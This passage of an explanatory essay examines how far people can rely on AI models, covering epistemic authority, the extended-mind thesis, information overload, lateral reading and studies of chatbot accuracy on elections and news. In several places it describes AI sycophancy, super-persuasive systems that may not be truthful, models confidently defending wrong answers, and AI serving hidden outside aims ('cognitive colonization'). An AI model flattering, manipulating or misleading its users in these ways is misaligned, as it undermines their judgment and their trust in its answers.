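Ferrario and colleagues deny that AI systems have genuine expertise, and they reject the idea that people have a duty to rely on a system because its predictions are accurate. But they think a person who successfully makes such a system their own can be part of a combined agent that has expertise and authority. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a notice announcing their paper, describes them as also allowing AI itself "weak authority in certain contexts".

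Others object that language models are indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care what is true. On this argument, a language model resembles a bullshitter because it produces plausible text whether or not the text is true.

Lackey's work on human testimony suggests a reply. A creationist teacher may not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* but may still teach it accurately, and pupils can learn it from the lesson because the teacher's statements on the subject are reliable. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly say that comparing AI with experts is meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert, though they think something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.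 Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts that current systems probably lack the intentions that testimony requires, but proposes treating them as if they were human witnesses when that helps answer a question about relying on them.

Denying that the machine is an authority is a bigger problem for preemption than for weighing. If the machine is not an authority, the buyer has no grounds for replacing their own reasons with its verdict, but can still treat the verdict as evidence. The odds calculation works whether or not the machine is an authority, provided the 9 to 1 figure is right.

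Indifference to truth could make that figure wrong. Bell mentions that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, affects whether people are justified in relying on them. Suppose a machine reports "no large repairs" for 90 per cent of buildings where that is true and 10 per cent of those where it is false. Its report is worth 9 to 1. If an eager buyer's questions raise that 10 per cent to 60 per cent, the same report is worth only 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, and the neighbour's complaint would easily outweigh it.

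### Arguments from a very persuasive machine

A machine that gives reasons for the user to judge may be no safer than one that gives only a verdict. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and argues that training difficulties make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If people often meet arguments from these systems, finding an argument convincing will no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion. The paper also warns that they could encourage motivated reasoning, since anyone could get an excellent argument for what they already wanted to believe.

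Grundmann gives an example of evidence losing its force. Someone sees widgets that look red and believes that they are red, then learns that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but looking red is no longer evidence that they are, however vivid the colour. Similarly, if a machine could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite conclusion, its argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and should leave the odds of the conclusion unchanged.

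Lackey says that when laypeople can't tell which expert is more reliable, they can still tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. A very persuasive machine could excel at all three and still be wrong, which is awkward for Lackey's view. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, but laypeople turn to these other qualities because reliability is hard to judge. A preemptionist can avoid the problem by ignoring the machine's arguments and looking only at its record, if one exists.

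Someone who weighs evidence can look for support that doesn't depend on how well the machine argues. If the machine says the roof will last twenty years and cites a surveyor on page 212, the buyer can read that page. This would expose an invented quotation, but it wouldn't reveal that an accurate quotation had been chosen to mislead, because the other surveyor's estimate of three years may be on page 230.

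## The view that person and machine think as one system

People who defer to a machine or weigh its answer are treating it as a separate source, like a doctor or a witness. They don't usually treat their own memory that way. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some objects outside the body work so much like memory that they are part of their user's mind. An AI model might be one of those objects.

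Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their imagination, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their parity principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

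### Otto's notebook

In their best-known example, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

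Clark and Chalmers think it adds a pointless step to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about what is in her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto's who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but walks to the wrong street, because he has a false belief that exists partly on paper.

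Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They consider the first three crucial and the fourth arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

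### Whether a chatbot meets the conditions

The flat buyer used the model for only one afternoon and so fails the first condition. Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to credit Otto with a belief if he had looked up the address once in a guidebook. Someone who asks a chatbot about meals, emails and medical symptoms all day comes closer to meeting the condition. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, a description that now fits a lot of people.

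Access is easy for anyone with a phone. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that extending our minds with online services makes us vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. But occasional failures wouldn't disqualify a chatbot, since Inga's memory counts as part of her mind even though she can't consult it while she is asleep. A bigger difference is that a chatbot writes a new answer each time, whereas Otto's notebook entry stays the same until he changes it. A buyer who asks about the roof may read at two o'clock that it is sound and at four that the surveyors disagree, which makes it hard to say what the buyer believed at three.

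Whether the third condition holds depends on the person. It holds for a buyer who reads the summary and signs, but not for one who looks up the page references.

The buyer clearly fails the fourth condition, because nobody can have endorsed 400 pages they haven't read. A chatbot that searched the user's own old notes would be more likely to meet it. Without this condition, anyone who met the other three would, oddly, already believe whatever the chatbot would tell them if they asked, including things about the roof that had never crossed their mind. Clark and Chalmers leave open a similar question, whether someone believes what is on the page in front of them before reading it.

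In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark said that properly integrated outside information "counts as part of your extended mind", and that more personalised AI would soon make extending the mind this way routine.

### The trouble with automatic endorsement

Automatic endorsement helps make the notebook part of Otto, but critics object to it in careless uses of AI. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, accept that AI could in theory extend human thinking but argue that most current products bypass it. People tend to mistake fluent writing for accurate writing, so a polished answer can satisfy them before they have thought about it. Xu and colleagues would prefer several AI agents to show the user where they disagree and let the user judge between them. A user who did this every time would think harder but would no longer endorse the answers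 automatically, and so would not meet Clark and Chalmers's third condition.

Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he checked the information when he decided what to write down. A chatbot user has no such earlier step, so an answer they don't check when they read it goes unchecked.

One solution is to test the machine on a batch of answers first. A buyer who had checked fifty of the model's page references against the documents, and found them all correct, could reasonably stop looking up each one. A model that got 6 per cent of its references wrong would still pass this test about one time in twenty. The buyer could still read the cited page whenever the model interpreted a clause. This selective trust fits the extended mind quite well, since people also trust their own memory more for some things than for others, such as faces over names. But the buyer has to test the machine before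 relying on it, and there is little time for that on the afternoon of the sale.

People can't always tell what they have endorsed, even in lists they wrote themselves. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out words to help remember them. When the researchers secretly added a word to a list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

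### New claims and other people's words

Unlike a notebook, which contains only what somebody wrote in it, a chatbot can produce a new claim that may be false. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins a separate term for AI's part in activities such as drawing and writing, and considers the risk that people will feel alienated from the work or lose creative ability.

Defenders of the extended mind can reply that the parts of a thinking system don't have to be alike. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes whose inner and outer parts are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated". Human memory also generates new content, since people sometimes remember things that never happened. These points may be enough for a chatbot to count as part of someone's mind, but they don't help the buyer much, because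 there is still no repair fund to pay for a roof, whichever part of the system invented it.

Otto also wrote his notebook himself, but Clark and Chalmers don't require this. They suggest that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. A secretary, an accountant or a very close partner could play a similar part, given enough trust, reliance and access. If an accountant can hold someone's beliefs about their tax, it seems arbitrary to exclude a machine just because its user didn't write the contents. The comparison with the waiter is weaker, because the waiter learned the customer's tastes from the customer, while the model's information about the building came from files that the seller's lawyer chose.

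### System 0

Unlike Otto's notebook, which does nothing until he opens it, some AI systems affect what people see before they ask a question. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, called System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2. In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) proposed a System 0, which emerges from a person's interactions with all the AI systems they use. They describe it as a preprocessor that shapes what reaches the other two systems. In *System 0*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) called it a cognitive extension.

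Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, are one example. According to *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026), they take over deciding which websites matter, and so shape what the person goes on to know. The flat buyer's summary could do the same. If it covers the lift, the repair fund and the lease but leaves out the roof, the buyer might think critically about everything it mentions, checking the fund's figures and questioning the lawyer about the lease, and still not consider the roof.

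Ganapini and colleagues distinguish AI systems from newspapers, which also decide what their readers hear about. An AI system can learn from a user's behaviour and change what it shows them, whereas a newspaper doesn't adjust itself to each reader. They don't count all AI as System 0, and they treat membership as a matter of degree, based on factors that include how reliable the system is, how closely it fits the individual, and how much the person trusts it. By their measure, greater trust makes a machine more a part of someone's mind, even if that trust is undeserved.

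Ganapini and colleagues also criticise Shaw and Nave, whose rival "System 3" is an AI that people consult about a problem they already have. Shaw and Nave say that people surrender to this AI, but nobody surrenders to a part of themselves. If that is right, a buyer who accepts the summary without checking has either surrendered to something outside themselves or carelessly trusted a part of their own mind, and would make the same mistake about the roof either way.

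The evidence for System 0 is still thin. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI would need to become an extension of the self, calls it a theoretical proposal that lacks direct empirical validation. Ganapini and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI suggestions for their emails had trouble telling the suggested wording from their own, which does look like merging. They also cite a "ghostwriter effect", in which people claim authorship of AI-written text without feeling that they own it. This seems to be evidence against merging, because people who feel that a text isn't theirs haven't merged with the system that wrote it. The cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?*, asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are really so different from those who do.

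### Whose aims the machine serves

Unlike Otto's notebook, a chatbot can make money for a company through what it tells its users. Participants in a discussion reported in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) worried that developers' design choices could manipulate people whose thinking had come to depend on AI.

Ganapini and colleagues accept the objection and build it into their theory. They use the term "cognitive colonization" for cases where an AI system has become part of how someone thinks but follows aims that outsiders chose. The person can't see these aims at work and wouldn't approve of them on reflection. A victim of ordinary manipulation might notice the outside influence and resist it, but a colonized person takes the machine's judgments for their own.

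People also have biases in their own intuitions that they would disown. Ganapini and colleagues reply that these biases are native because they belong to the person's brain, whereas the AI's biases were added later. This reply is awkward for a theory that grew out of the idea that the boundary of the skull doesn't matter. A better distinction might be that somebody chose the machine's aims and can change them for their own benefit.

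Ganapini and colleagues see a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute as a direct test of colonization, and it is their best evidence. People made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI system, and they kept showing the same bias after the help stopped. But the experiment may show only that people learned the bias from the AI, just as a student can learn a mistake from a teacher and repeat it for years without the teacher becoming part of the student's mind.

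### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People work with AI in different ways. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a December 2025 working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, participants read interview notes and business data about three brands of a fictional company, then wrote a memo telling its chief executive which brand to invest in. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and on how persuasive it was.

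In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) studied consultants who all had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's best, and could use it as they liked. They recorded nearly 5,000 interactions and grouped people by whether the person or the tool decided what to do and how to do it. The shares of people in each group add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

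| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who decided what to do | Person | Person | AI |
| Who decided how to do it | Largely the AI | Person | AI |
| Accuracy | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | About equal to centaurs | About equal to cyborgs | Lowest |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes professionals as cyborgs, centaurs or self-automators. Cyborgs worked with the AI at every stage, breaking the task into steps, challenging its answers and asking it to check its own work. Centaurs used it for particular jobs. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts, and 44 per cent of them handed in the output unchanged. Self-automators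 learned little from the exercise, while centaurs learned more about business and cyborgs learned more about using AI.

Cyborgs pushed back too often to meet the condition of automatic endorsement, although they sound most like a person and machine thinking as one. Self-automators met the condition much better. Centaurs, who kept their own thinking more separate from the machine, were more accurate than either group. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check a wrong answer and were persuaded when it confidently defended that answer. Their memos could still be as persuasive as a centaur's, so a chief executive could receive a persuasive memo recommending the wrong brand.

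These results don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have been better at the task to begin with, and there were only about 34 of them (14 per cent of 244). With a model that made fewer mistakes on this task, the self-automators might have done best.

### Responsibility for mistakes

If person and machine are one system, the machine's mistake is also the person's. If Inga misremembered the address and went to 51st Street, she couldn't excuse herself by blaming her memory. She might still be blameless, because people forgive an honest slip of memory more readily than reliance on a memory known to be bad. Similarly, if a buyer missed the roof because the summary left it out, the mistake would be theirs, but their degree of fault would depend on what reason they had to doubt the summary.

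The one-system view gives people at work a fairly simple answer about who is responsible. Rousse and Scapini describe practitioners who have to supervise work they couldn't do themselves while remaining responsible for the results. Under this view, a consultant who hands in an AI-written memo can't pass the blame to the AI. The consultant could also take the credit, which some of the centaurs felt uneasy about doing.

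Unlike human memory, an AI model has a manufacturer, and other people may be able to change its answers. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Suppose the seller's agent secretly altered an assistant that the buyer had relied on for years, so that its answers left out roof repairs. On this view, this would be closer to tampering with the buyer's memory than to lying. The buyer would still hold the false belief about the roof, but the agent would be mostly to blame for it.

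## The view that people should take in less

Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. The economist Herbert Simon explained this in a 1971 talk by describing neighbours whose pair of rabbits bred until lettuce was scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes him as saying that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He suggested that his friends count the time they spent reading their newspaper as part of its cost. The flat buyer's 400 pages take more than eight hours to read, though the seller's lawyer could send them in seconds.

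Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) credits Simon with shifting the discussion from the supply of information to the shortage of attention. Simon therefore held that an information system eases the load on people only if it absorbs more of the information they would otherwise have received than it puts out. Little's *Information and Attention* discusses Simon's talk under the heading "Listen and Think More, Talk Less".

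An AI summary that turns 400 pages into one seems to pass the test easily when it replaces pages someone would have read. The buyer would have read about 190 pages by five o'clock and now reads one, plus any pages needed to check it. The test counts only what people would otherwise have received, so a summary of a report that nobody was going to open gives its reader one more page to read.

AI also makes text easy to write. The marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector in 2025 and estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles. Graphite also found that people had written about 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results, so much of the AI-written text may reach few readers. Email is harder to avoid. If a managing agent has a model expand three bullet points into two pages, and the owners have another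 model shorten them to three bullet points, the owners are no better off than if they had received the original points, and either model may have introduced a mistake.

### Whether more information makes decisions worse

Taking in less would be an easy choice if extra information made people decide badly. The usual evidence is the upside-down U curve, which Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert set out in *Human Information Processing* (1967). In their version, as a situation became more complex, people's thinking first became more complex and then less so. They judged the complexity of thinking by how many distinctions people drew and how well they connected them. The peak was higher for some people than for others. Later writers often treat the curve as if it were about decisions, although complex thinking is not the same as a correct decision. The University of Arkansas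 paper *How Information Volume and Member Characteristics Affect Group Decision Making* calls the curve for decisions well established, but adds that little research has tested it in groups.

In 1974, Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn asked people to choose a laundry detergent from 4, 8 or 12 brands, with 2, 4 or 6 facts about each. A choice counted as correct if it was the brand closest to the ideal detergent that person had described. People chose correctly less often when the total number of facts was highest, although they felt more satisfied and more certain. A follow-up with 192 housewives by Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, tended to confirm the result.

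The psychologist Edward Russo reanalysed the detergent data the same year and came to the opposite conclusion, in a reply whose title began "More Information Is Better". Jacoby's team had measured load by multiplying the number of brands by the number of facts per brand. But adding brands makes the task harder even for someone who copes well with the information, because a random choice is right 25 per cent of the time with 4 brands and only 8 per cent with 12. When Russo separated the two factors, more facts per brand went with better choices.

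Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 50 per cent of people find the best of 4 brands and 40 per cent find the best of 12. If $p$ is the share who choose correctly and $g$ is the share who would do so by guessing, one common correction for guessing is

$$\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

This gives 33 per cent for 4 brands and 35 per cent for 12, so the apparent harm disappears. Jacoby himself wrote in 1984 that consumers could be overloaded but generally wouldn't be, because they stop looking long before that point.

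Newer evidence from accounting is less reassuring. Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed studies of people making judgments from financial information. As the load increased, people became less consistent, agreed less with one another, and used a smaller share of the information. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less closely, though most of the studies found no significant change in confidence itself. A buyer who has read six years of accounts may therefore feel just as sure with less reason to be. More time tended to improve accuracy.

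### Too many options

A better-known set of experiments varied the number of options. In a study from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30 per cent bought a jam when the table held six, but only 3 per cent did when it held 24.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large sets 34. The average harm from the larger set was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no harm. But results varied a lot between experiments, and people who knew the products or already had clear preferences did better with more choice.

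In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found a significant overall effect once they took into account how hard the task is, how complex the options are, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they mean to buy or only to browse.

In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) showed how both results could be right. They argued that satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, and that the peak differs between people and tasks. Suppose novices are happiest with 10 options and experienced shoppers with 20, and satisfaction falls off equally on either side. Given 6 or 24 options, novices will prefer 6, because it is 4 away from their peak and 24 is 14 away. Experienced shoppers will prefer 24 by the same margin. If the two groups are the same size, the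 average effect is zero, although both would be less satisfied with 50 options than with either 6 or 24.

More options can also help people act. Collins's *More options, more action* describes a 2025 trial with 402 primary care physicians. Of those offered two or more suitable alternatives to a patient's current treatment, 62 per cent chose an alternative, compared with 44 per cent of those offered only one. That is perhaps unsurprising, since a longer list is more likely to include something the physician likes.

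Most of these experiments measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were, and neither shows whether they chose well. The flat buyer also has only two options, with many pages to read about them. So the best reason for the buyer to read less is that eight hours of reading won't fit into four, even if every extra page improved the decision a little.

### Critical ignoring

Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) call the skill of choosing what to leave unread "critical ignoring". In *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*, they argue that someone who tried to think critically about every source online would never get round to reading the good ones. Close reading also rewards people who publish rubbish to attract attention, because they get the attention whether or not the reader believes them.

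Proponents of this view recommend three methods: self-nudging, ignoring trolls and lateral reading. Self-nudging means arranging your surroundings so that distractions don't reach you, for instance by switching off notifications or receiving messages only at set times. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends this because platforms have used people's sensitivity to rewards to build habits that are hard to resist by willpower. It helps to ignore trolls because science denialists can use an argument to make it look as if there is a debate when there isn't. The flat buyer has little use for these two methods, except to silence the phone until five. Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it and checking what other sources say about it.

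### Lateral reading

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they judged live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract and references.

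One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read about the split on Wikipedia, followed its sources, and went back to the article only after a minute and twenty seconds. He then noticed a phrase about not singling out any group. He took it to be about gay pupils and said he would otherwise have missed it. Most historians stayed on the page and read the article. Seven of the 10 mentioned the references, generally as a reason to trust it. Sixty per cent of the students judged the College the more reliable of the two.

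In another task, participants judged minimumwage.com, which argued against raising wages. The site described its parent organisation as a non-profit research group, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had set up both the site and the organisation.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College (out of 2) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
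| Average time on its first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who found it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers did better while reading less of the original page, so the study is good evidence for ignoring some information. But the study was small, and fact-checkers check information for a living.

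The Week's *Critical ignoring* sensibly advises readers to be suspicious of material that gives no sources. But the historians' mistake shows that citing sources doesn't make material trustworthy. References are even weaker evidence of reliability now that a language model can supply them in seconds.

*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* describes the steps as examining who is behind the information, examining the evidence, and comparing it with independent sources. Schools have often taught almost the opposite. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts lateral reading with checklists such as the CRAAP test, which has students judge the page itself by its currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose.

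The seller's side supplied all 400 of the flat buyer's pages, so reading laterally would mean checking other sources. The buyer could search for the two roof surveyors by name and find that one of them works mainly for the managing agent. Ten minutes of searching might be more useful than reading another 40 pages of meeting records.

### When searching makes things worse

People who leave a page to check it can end up more misled. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) describe five experiments they ran between 2019 and 2021. They gave people popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate the same articles. In the first, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true,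 a relative increase of 19 per cent.

In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Among those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent switched to calling it true. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it switched to calling it false. The effect was about as large when new participants searched for the same articles months later, by which time fact-checks might have appeared.

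The fifth experiment recorded what Google returned, and the increase was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77 per cent of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Reliable outlets don't use that phrase, so searching for it mostly returns sites that do. Searches with "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable results 63 per cent of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

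These results warrant caution. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose rating wouldn't change if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, so it partly made people more likely to believe articles in general. Searching doesn't always backfire, either. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching than before.

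Aslett's experiments show that "look it up" is poor advice by itself. They don't show that lateral reading fails when people do it well, because most of the participants had no training in it. Someone who pastes the famine story's headline into a search engine is checking whether anyone else is saying the same thing, whereas a fact-checker would look into who published it. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians had a similar problem when she tried to investigate minimumwage.com. She searched for a garbled version of its name, got a page of results from the organisation behind it, and gave up.

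### Deciding on one good clue

Some decision rules ignore information even when it is reliable and available. In 1996, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed one called take-the-best. To choose between two options, you rank the clues by how often they point to the right answer. You start with the best clue, and if it favours one option, you choose that option and stop. Otherwise, you go to the next clue.

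Suppose the buyer is comparing two flats and wants the one with the smaller repair bills over the next five years. In this invented example, each percentage is how often a clue is right when it applies to only one of the flats.

| Clue, best first | Right | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owners have not voted for major works | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| The repair fund is large | 80% | Yes | No |
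| The roof is under ten years old | 70% | No | Yes |
| No owner is behind with the service charge | 65% | No | Yes |

The first clue doesn't separate the flats. The second favours A, so the buyer chooses A and never looks at the roof.

Someone who weighed all the evidence would choose Flat B instead. The repair fund favours A by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The roof favours B by 70 to 30 and the service charge favours it by 65 to 35, and if the clues are independent, these odds multiply to about 4.3 to 1. Flat B therefore has a 52 per cent chance of being the better flat. The buyer who stopped early has a 48 per cent chance of having chosen the better flat, four percentage points lower, but avoided looking up four facts. The loss would be larger if several more clues favoured B, or if the clues were nearly equal in quality.

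With real data, the shortcut is sometimes more accurate than methods that use more information. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. On cases it had not been fitted to, it was right 71 per cent of the time and used 2.4 clues on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, used 7.7 and was right 68 per cent of the time. Regression had fitted the original cases better, but some of the patterns it fitted were due to chance.

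But somebody has to know which clues are best. A first-time buyer probably hasn't seen enough buildings to rank the clues, but could phone a property lawyer who has, then have the model find those few facts in the documents with page numbers.

### How to know what to ignore

The main objection to this view is that you can't tell what is safe to ignore until you have judged it, and judging it takes the attention you were trying to save. The American College of Pediatricians (2023) raised a similar objection to Wineburg and McGrew's study. It called the authors biased, and pointed out that the two groups who scrutinised the articles reached very different conclusions from the group that "ignored the text and sought opinions on the Internet". If the opinions the fact-checkers found were themselves prejudiced, ignoring the article only meant having to judge those opinions instead.

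The College has a point about the bullying task, which rewarded participants for reaching a particular view of the College. Someone who distrusts the civil liberties groups that the fact-checkers read might not accept that view. But the minimum wage task asked whether a public relations firm had set up the site, which doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and the fact-checkers did best there too. The size of each medical organisation is also a matter of fact.

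Judging a source is usually easier than judging all of its claims. A reader can find out in a few minutes who pays a surveyor, but would need another surveyor to check the survey. Knowing who pays the surveyor also helps the reader judge everything else the surveyor wrote.

Refusing to choose what to ignore doesn't help either, because someone else then makes the choice. The buyer will still have at least 210 pages unread at five o'clock, and if the buyer reads from the top, the lawyer who arranged the files has decided which ones. Search engines make similar decisions for their users. Khanna (2025), in *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, proposes a measure of how much of the available information a search lets people see, and finds that making people aware of it reduced their resistance to factual information.

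The remaining part of the objection is that mistakes about what to ignore are hard to discover. People may eventually notice that a source they trusted was wrong, but they never see what they missed in a good source they ignored. Research doesn't yet offer much help with this. *Strategies for managing information overload* (Kashlot, Ruthven and Moshfeghi, 2025) describes the work on remedies for overload as fragmented.

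A quick precaution is to read a few of the rejected pages at random. Suppose the buyer has picked out 30 pages and set aside 370, of which 37 matter. Reading 20 of the rejected pages takes about 25 minutes and has a nearly 90 per cent chance of turning up at least one that matters, which would warn the buyer that the selection was bad. If only one of the 370 pages matters, the chance of finding it is about 5 per cent.

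## How reliable machines are at digesting large volumes, and how anyone can know

In the example for the track-record argument, the machine's 90 per cent accuracy on questions about the flat's documents was an assumption. Getting a real figure requires giving models similar work and grading the results against correct answers. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with questions about elections and the news.

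### Error rates on elections and news

Election rules suit this kind of test because they are written down, differ from place to place and change often. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a test of six models that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, ran in June 2026. Each was the model its company offered free by default, with web search switched on. Each model answered 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, on matters such as registering and voting by post, giving 900 answers in English. Researchers had already compiled a full answer to every question from official sources. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded the answers.

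The analysts sorted the faulty answers into three groups. An incomplete answer was right on the main point but left out something, such as a required step, without which people could lose their vote. An outdated answer gave the dates or rules of an earlier election. An inaccurate answer contradicted the reference or included a made-up requirement, deadline, document or contact. About 16 per cent of the English answers were incomplete, 6 per cent outdated and 6 per cent inaccurate. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

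OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 per cent, while the other four models did so between 61 and 66 per cent of the time. Across all six models, the rate was 71 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Spanish.

A later test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, had similar results. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported that 14 per cent of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said the web version gave comparable results.

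Forum AI found a much higher error rate in four chatbots. It asked them more than 3,100 questions on many subjects, and nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 per cent of the election answers failed.

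The best-known figure for news comes from an older study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. In all, 31 per cent of answers had a significant problem with sourcing, 20 per cent with accuracy and 14 per cent with missing context. Gemini raised the average a lot, since 76 per cent of its answers had a significant problem, against about 34 per cent for the other three together.

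When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact. The same answer linked to a Telegraph video as the source, but the video contained none of the information.

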